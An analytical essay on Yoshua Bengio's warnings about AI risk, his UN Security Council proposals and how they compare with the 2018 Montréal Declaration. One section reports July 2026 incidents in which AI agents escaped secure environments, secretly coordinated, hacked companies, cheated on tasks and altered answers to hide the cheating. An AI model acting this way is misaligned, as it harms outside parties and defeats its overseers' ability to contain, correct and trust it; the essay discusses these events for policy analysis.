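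A guardrail is also likely to be expensive, because it has to understand an agent's plans well enough to see what is wrong with them and so probably can't be much less capable than the agent. The 2026 edition puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio has responded by raising more money. An AFP interview, published in The Korea Times as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), puts the new funding from Canada and Germany at 300 million Canadian dollars. In October Bengio wrote "more than $200 million", which is about the same if he meant US dollars. He also wrote that the two governments had "committed" the money, a weaker claim than AFP's that LawZero had received it. The new funding is roughly seven times what LawZero started with, and perhaps enough to develop one leading system at 2025 prices. Bengio says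 he has a plan to secure billions more.

### The July incidents and the Security Council

In July 2026, AI agents inside OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) described how the agents had secretly cooperated beforehand. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from internal environments that were supposed to be secure and had hacked into companies.

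Bengio saw this as the sort of behaviour he had been predicting since 2023. In an essay for TIME on 9 September, *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), he called the incidents "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI. A week later he told AFP that humanity was "losing control" and that AI needed guardrails like those for nuclear arms. By October he was writing of "the recent loss of control over AI agents".

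"Preview" is the most accurate of these descriptions. The 2026 edition defines loss of control as a situation in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and the July attack did not go that far. But the attack does weaken one of that edition's reassurances, that researchers had seen such behaviour mainly in rudimentary forms in the laboratory. It also bears on Bengio's old dispute with LeCun. The agents evaded the people in charge of them, as Bengio had feared. But people noticed and could look for the causes, as LeCun expected with early failures, though one incident cannot show whether the next will be as easy to survive.

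On 23 September Bengio addressed the UN Security Council. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* he named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He told the members that the agents had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. He acknowledged that many people suspected the companies of a marketing stunt, and replied that independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He then asked for these rules:

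- Nobody may develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm, and developers must show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy.
- Developers must monitor and report all security incidents, using a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism.
- Governments should license frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy.
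- Companies must carry liability insurance.

Bengio had already proposed licences and outside audits to the Senate in 2023. The insurance proposal is new, and companies would pay higher premiums for systems that insurers consider dangerous. Insurance would work better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes, since no insurer could pay for a disaster on the scale of a pandemic.

The demand for proof before training is the most radical. The 2026 edition says that developers cannot fully predict how a model will behave after training, and that tests before release do not reliably show its risks. If so, probably no one could now supply the proof for a more capable system, and the rule would in practice stop companies from training one until the science improves. Bengio seems willing to accept this. "We need to slow down," he wrote in October, and "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable."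 Taken literally, that standard is too strict, because regulators of aviation and nuclear energy routinely accept small risks. He had also earlier answered the charge of Pascal's wager by saying that the probability of catastrophe is too large to ignore, which conflicts with a standard under which the size of the probability doesn't matter.

### The appeal to leave the companies

In February 2026 Bengio told Transformer that the slow progress on managing risks left the matter "in the hands of the policymakers". But in his appeal to the staff of frontier companies, published on 8 October, he wrote that he did not believe sufficient regulation would come in time, "even while the companies ask for it". He addressed the appeal to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work, and asked people who put safety first to leave.

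He grants that employees have "real reasons" to stay, since they have far more information and resources than the public and can use them to do good. The case for staying is stronger than he makes it. If the most careful people leave, the company will still have its models and competitors, but fewer employees who would object to a dangerous release. Outsiders also depend partly on the companies for evidence. Most leading developers now test new models for abilities relevant to loss of control, and someone has to do those tests well.

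Bengio answers that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic a few weeks earlier. Coxon described an atmosphere of "almost resignation", in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own part of it as safe as they can. Whether leaving would do more good probably depends on how many go. A company can replace one researcher, but it would struggle to replace a large part of its safety staff. Bengio also has an interest in the answer, because he uses the same appeal to recruit for LawZero, which he writes lacks time "and people like you".

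The companies' main defence is that if one of them slows down alone, a less responsible competitor or China will get there first. Bengio told the Security Council that the race "is not a law of nature" but results from choices the companies make. He said, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." In October he added that neither the United States nor China nor any of the companies is prepared to build such AI safely.

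This last point is his best answer. Racing makes sense only if the winner can control what it builds, and if nobody can, the country or company that finishes first gains nothing. But this isn't a complete answer, because a company may agree that its own chances of success are poor and still believe that its rivals' are worse, which gives it a reason to continue.

Bengio urges governments not to repeat the failure of a 1946 plan in which the United States offered to place the atomic bomb under international control. The plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. This example suggests that seeing the danger clearly is not enough to stop such a race, and that each side also needs some assurance that the other will stop. Bengio seems to recognise this, since he told the Council not to count on the companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for international agreements.

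Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, had spoken at the same Council meeting. According to Bengio, their speeches were very similar to his, and Altman said, "We have a choice in front of us." Bengio replied in the appeal that they do not act like leaders who believe they have a choice. His tone was no calmer in late November, when the headline of a CBS News interview quoted him again describing AI development as a race: *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026).

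## What the declaration and his later positions share, and where they conflict

Bengio presents his warnings as a continuation of his work on the declaration. In his June 2023 FAQ, he cites it as an example of his earlier concern with discrimination and concentrated power. A few months later, he told the journalist Garrison Lovely that it was "just a natural continuation" to ask what could go wrong next as AI became more powerful (*Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, Obsolete). He is mostly right, but some clauses he helped write don't fit his later demands.

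The clauses have numbers in Montréal Declaration Responsible AI's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). For example, 8.3 is the third clause of the eighth principle, prudence. These clauses come closest to what Bengio has asked for since 2023:

| Clause | Declaration, 2018 | Bengio since 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 | Limit harmful uses of AI research | Some knowledge may be too dangerous to share | Stricter |
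| 8.2 | Restrict access when dangerous misuse is highly probable | Even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable | Much stricter |
| 8.3 | Test AI systems before they go on the market | Prove safety before training and before deployment | Much stricter |
| 5.4 | Report errors and security breaches | Report all security incidents | Nearly the same |
| 5.7 | Be able to verify that systems do what people programmed them for | Same aim, but nobody yet knows how | Kept |
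| 6.2 | Help end domination based on power, wealth or knowledge | Agree by treaty not to dominate others with AI | Extended to countries |
| 9.3 | Leave the decision to kill to human beings | Keep military AI under democratic control | Probably kept |
| 5.10, 6.7 | Keep research open and support shared algorithms | Restrict the most capable models unless they are demonstrably safe | Partly reversed |
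| 9.5 | Don't blame developers when people use a reliable system as intended | Require liability insurance | Partly in conflict |

### Testing, reporting and domination

Clause 8.3 requires strict tests of reliability and security before an AI system goes on the market, and gives public authorities access to those tests. Bengio's request to the Security Council adds a check before training. The earlier check matters because a company can use a model internally without ever selling it. The July 2026 attacks came from agents inside the companies, so a rule about products on the market might not have covered them.

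Bengio's position on reporting has hardly changed. The 2018 text is more demanding in one respect, since clause 5.4 also gives the people affected by a fault the right to hear about it, and clause 8.5 calls for worldwide publication of flaws in dangerous sectors. His main addition is a common definition of an incident. Without one, a company could decide that an AI agent's escape was only a bug.

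Clause 5.7 comes closest to addressing loss of control. It requires that people be able to verify "at all times" that AI systems are doing what they were programmed to do. But in his July 2024 essay, Bengio pointed out that engineers design only how a network learns, and that what it learns is too complex and opaque for them to rule out hidden intentions. In April 2026 he told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that an AI that seems honest may be "just pretending", because it probably knows when it is being tested. Taken literally, clause 5.7 would therefore already prohibit today's most capable models. Bengio probably did not read it this way in 2018, when he considered loss of control science fiction.

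Bengio was already concerned about domination in 2018, and opposing it has since become more important to him. He proposed to Wiblin a treaty whose members would develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits, and not use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily. He also said that a dangerous concentration of power was probably now more likely than loss of control, because he could see a technical way to prevent the latter.

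But his remedies could make that danger worse. Licences and expensive safety requirements favour large companies, while the declaration's clause 7.6 calls for enough variety in AI services to prevent monopolies. Bengio would require the companies' boards to include civil society, independent scientists and the international community, which could restrain a monopoly but would not create competitors.

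There is less evidence of Bengio's later position on the decision to kill. He campaigned against autonomous weapons before 2019. In the Obsolete interview, he called military dominance through AI a "big scary thing" and wanted democratic oversight to stop defensive AI from being used to attack. In his speech to the Security Council, he made no demand about autonomous weapons. Neither the interview nor the speech repeats or conflicts with clause 9.3.

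### Clause 8.2 and a 1% chance of catastrophe

Clause 8.2 advises restricting public access to an algorithm only if its misuse both endangers public health or safety and "has a high probability of occurrence".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company wants to publish a model for medical research. Experts expect the research to save 20,000 lives, but they also see a 1% chance that someone will use the model to start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The clause does not apply, because 1% is not a high probability. But the declaration's general principle of prudence still applies, and it could still rule out publication.

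An expected-loss calculation multiplies the probability by the number of deaths. The result is 100,000 expected deaths, five times the number of lives saved, so the company should not publish. Bengio has often reasoned this way. In his FAQ, he agreed that people should weigh risks by their uncertainty but insisted that they also consider the size of the harm. His statement of October 2026 that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable leads to the same decision without a calculation.

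The two standards differ when the probability falls:

| Chance of the pandemic | Expected deaths | Clause 8.2 | Expected loss | No risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000,000 | Restrict | Withhold | Withhold |
| 1% | 100,000 | Does not apply | Withhold | Withhold |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | Does not apply | Publish | Withhold |

On these figures, the expected-loss calculation favours publication at any probability below 0.2%. Someone who accepts no risk would withhold the model even at one in a billion, whatever the benefits. The two standards would always lead to the same decision only if the loss were infinite. In his reply to the charge of Pascal's wager, Bengio wrote that there is no need to assume infinite losses.

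Refusing all risk also fails when both choices are dangerous. Withholding the model might help its owner gain excessive power, which Bengio also counts as a catastrophe. If the chance of that were 0.5%, a person who accepts no risk could neither publish the model nor withhold it. Someone willing to weigh risks could still compare the two dangers by calculating the expected loss from each.

Most of Bengio's other statements are less absolute. Fortune quoted him in 2025 as saying that even a 1% chance of extinction or of destroying democracies is "not acceptable", and he repeated the figure to Wiblin. Someone can reject a 1% risk and still accept a much smaller one. He also told Wiblin that his mathematical work aims for a "vanishingly small" probability that an AI will do something bad of its own accord. Since that goal is a very low risk rather than zero, the sentence from October is probably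 best read as an overstatement.

In practice, nobody knows that the probability is 1%. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio invoked the precautionary principle for cases where the harm is extreme and its likelihood unknown. His example was geoengineering, which people avoid because they cannot yet show with climate models that it would do more good than harm. This justifies caution better than an invented percentage does, but it doesn't settle how much evidence should be enough to go ahead.

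Clause 8.2 also leaves unclear whether "misuse" includes dangerous attempts that fail. If a million people download a model and one in 100,000 tries to misuse it, there will almost certainly be some attempts, even if the chance that any of them causes a pandemic is still 1%. The clause would then apply if dangerous attempts count as misuse, but not if only successful ones do.

### Open research and open weights

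The declaration supported openness in 2018 but already set limits on it. Clause 5.10 states that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all", and clause 6.7 supports shared algorithms and the open data needed to train them. Neither clause contains an exception, but the drafters explained that, as a general rule, one principle sets the limits of another, so clause 8.2 can restrict openness. Clause 5.5 requires public access to the code that authorities use to make decisions, unless the algorithm would be seriously dangerous if misused.

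Since 2023 Bengio has drawn those limits much more tightly, particularly for open weights, which let anyone run and modify a model. In his FAQ, he suggested withholding the code and weights of general-purpose systems that people could turn into weapons, and some of the engineering tricks that make them work. He wanted to restrict only systems that are not demonstrably safe. Withholding the tricks conflicts with clause 5.10 more directly than withholding the weights does, because the clause is about research.

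In 2024, Bengio still thought that publishing models might do more good than harm for the time being. Academics needed them for safety research, and the models did not yet seem powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. He worried about later models because attackers find weaknesses more easily in an open model, the developer can't repair copies already downloaded, and further training can bring out dangerous abilities. In his 2025 talk he added that a user can delete the lines of code containing the safety checks, but he acknowledged that his own group benefits from open models and that they spread power more widely.

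Bengio's position on dual use had moved a long way by the 2024 essay. Clause 8.1 is about limiting harmful uses of research, but in the essay he questioned whether some results, such as the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, should be public at all. He called the question of whether it is always good to share knowledge freely "painful for me".

Bengio still supports open science. In September 2024 he and the social scientist Alondra Nelson co-sponsored *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (Mila, 2024). Its signatories commit to "promoting open science", particularly in work that matters for global AI governance and safety. Publishing safety research is compatible with keeping dangerous methods secret, but it is hard to decide what to publish when the same result makes a model both safer and more capable.

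The best argument for open weights is that secrecy leaves a few companies in control of the technology. Bengio answers that elected governments, not chief executives, should decide what is too dangerous to publish, and that trustworthy researchers could inspect the code without being able to take a copy. His answer fits the declaration's demand for democratic control, but inspection would only let outsiders check what the companies do, whereas shared algorithms would let them build their own systems.

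### Blame and insurance

Under clause 9.5, it is not reasonable to blame an AI system's developers or users for harm it causes if it has proved reliable and was used as intended. Montréal Declaration Responsible AI defines a reliable system in its glossary as one with a probability of success between 51% and 100%. Taken literally, this makes even a system that fails 40 times in 100 reliable, so clause 9.5 would excuse its developers, though the drafters presumably did not want that.

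Compulsory liability insurance does not necessarily contradict clause 9.5, because blame is a moral judgement and insurance is mainly a way to pay for harm. A government can require every driver to have insurance without blaming each of them for an accident. The declaration needs something like this. Clause 9.1 allows only human beings to be held responsible and clause 9.5 excuses the people most closely involved, so a patient injured by a reliable diagnostic system might find nobody responsible.

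Clause 9.5 conflicts with any liability law that treats developers as at fault whenever their systems cause harm. But the clause would rarely protect developers of frontier AI, who would first have to prove that their systems are reliable. By contrast, clause 9.4 holds people responsible if they negligently allow an AI system to commit an offence. At the Security Council, Bengio said the agents' actions "would be crimes if committed by a human". If negligence made those actions possible, the declaration already supports holding the companies responsible.

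### Where harm comes from and who decides

In the declaration, harm comes from the way people and institutions build and use AI, such as when an employer monitors staff, a government promotes a way of life, or a company trains a model on biased data. The declaration's glossary neutrally describes reinforcement learning as the technique with which AI beat humans at Go, but five years later Bengio wanted the Senate to restrict or ban it.

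Bengio now considers the AI system itself a possible source of harm. In his 2025 talk he distinguished an AI's mistakes from harm it intends. A mistake might kill somebody, he said, but getting rid of humanity would take many coordinated actions over a long time. That is why he cares so much about what an AI is trying to achieve. The contrast with 2018 is only partial, because two of his three global threats, misuse and concentrated power, still come from people.

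The Montreal Declaration also draws its authority from the public, while most of Bengio's later texts rely on the expertise of the scientists behind them. Its preamble leaves it "up to the citizens" to determine the moral and political ends that make risks worth taking. Academics wrote the final text, but they drew on months of public workshops. The 21 researchers and policy experts who signed the Manhattan Declaration promise to help the public understand AI and make informed choices, but they did not ask the public to help write it.

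Bengio still wants decisions about AI to be made democratically, and told the Security Council that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all." In the FAQ he wanted a large, diverse group of people to decide which systems to develop and which safety checks to run. This commitment is hard to reconcile with his refusal to accept any risk of catastrophe, which would rule out even a tiny risk that citizens were willing to take in return for a cure for cancer.

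In his testimony, recorded on openparliament.ca, Dilhac gave experts a smaller role, since he wanted them to work out solutions together with citizens. He also objected that companies wanted to write ethical principles in place of citizens and experts, and laws in place of parliaments. But one of the declaration's own authors, the McGill computer scientist Joëlle Pineau, also directed Facebook's AI lab in Montreal. Dilhac testified before Bengio's warnings, so he was not judging them, but he would probably find a safety decision made by experts alone incomplete.

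### Does catastrophic risk distract from present harms?

In his introduction to the Obsolete interview, Lovely writes that AI ethics researchers often argue that people who warn of extinction exaggerate what AI can do and distract from the harm it already causes. He interviewed more than three dozen people for a magazine article on the dispute. The objection has some force because public attention is limited. A parliament that spends its time on hypothetical superhuman AI has less time for people already denied loans by software because of their race.

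In June 2023, Bengio called the objection that discussing catastrophic risks distracts from AI's present harms "a very important point". He denied that society had to choose between them, and asked whether people should ignore future sea level rises because climate change already causes droughts. But by the autumn, he told Lovely that the objection was "not an honest argument". This was unfair, since someone can sincerely worry that attention is limited. In 2024, Bengio wrote that people had asked him to stop talking about catastrophic risks. He replied that those focused on present harms and those focused on catastrophic risks both want governments to regulate AI, and that their quarrel helps the companies that oppose regulation.

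The comparison with climate change is only partly convincing. Cutting emissions reduces both droughts and sea level rise, but a register of models trained with enormous computing power does nothing to stop a small lending program from discriminating. Bengio is more convincing when he points out that audits and public oversight can address both kinds of harm, though he does not show that a society will deal with both. This would require laws that cover ordinary systems as well as the most capable ones.

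Bengio also claimed in the FAQ that media attention to extinction risk was helping efforts against present harms more than anything before it. His evidence was recent declarations by US President Joe Biden and British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. These statements show that AI had become a political priority, but not that anyone suffered less discrimination as a result.

Bengio's own work provides some evidence for the critics. The narrower 2026 edition of the international report has no sections on bias, privacy or copyright, though that was a deliberate choice of scope. His list of dangers has also become shorter. *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (University Affairs, April 2024) still included surveillance and systemic discrimination among the risks he was warning about. By December 2025, his *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) focused on chaos caused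 by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control. He gave the Security Council much the same list, without discrimination or jobs, though a body that deals with threats to peace was an unlikely place to raise them. He is still concerned about surveillance, but mainly as a tool that could keep a dictatorship in power. His focus has clearly narrowed, but that is weak evidence about the attention of governments or the public.
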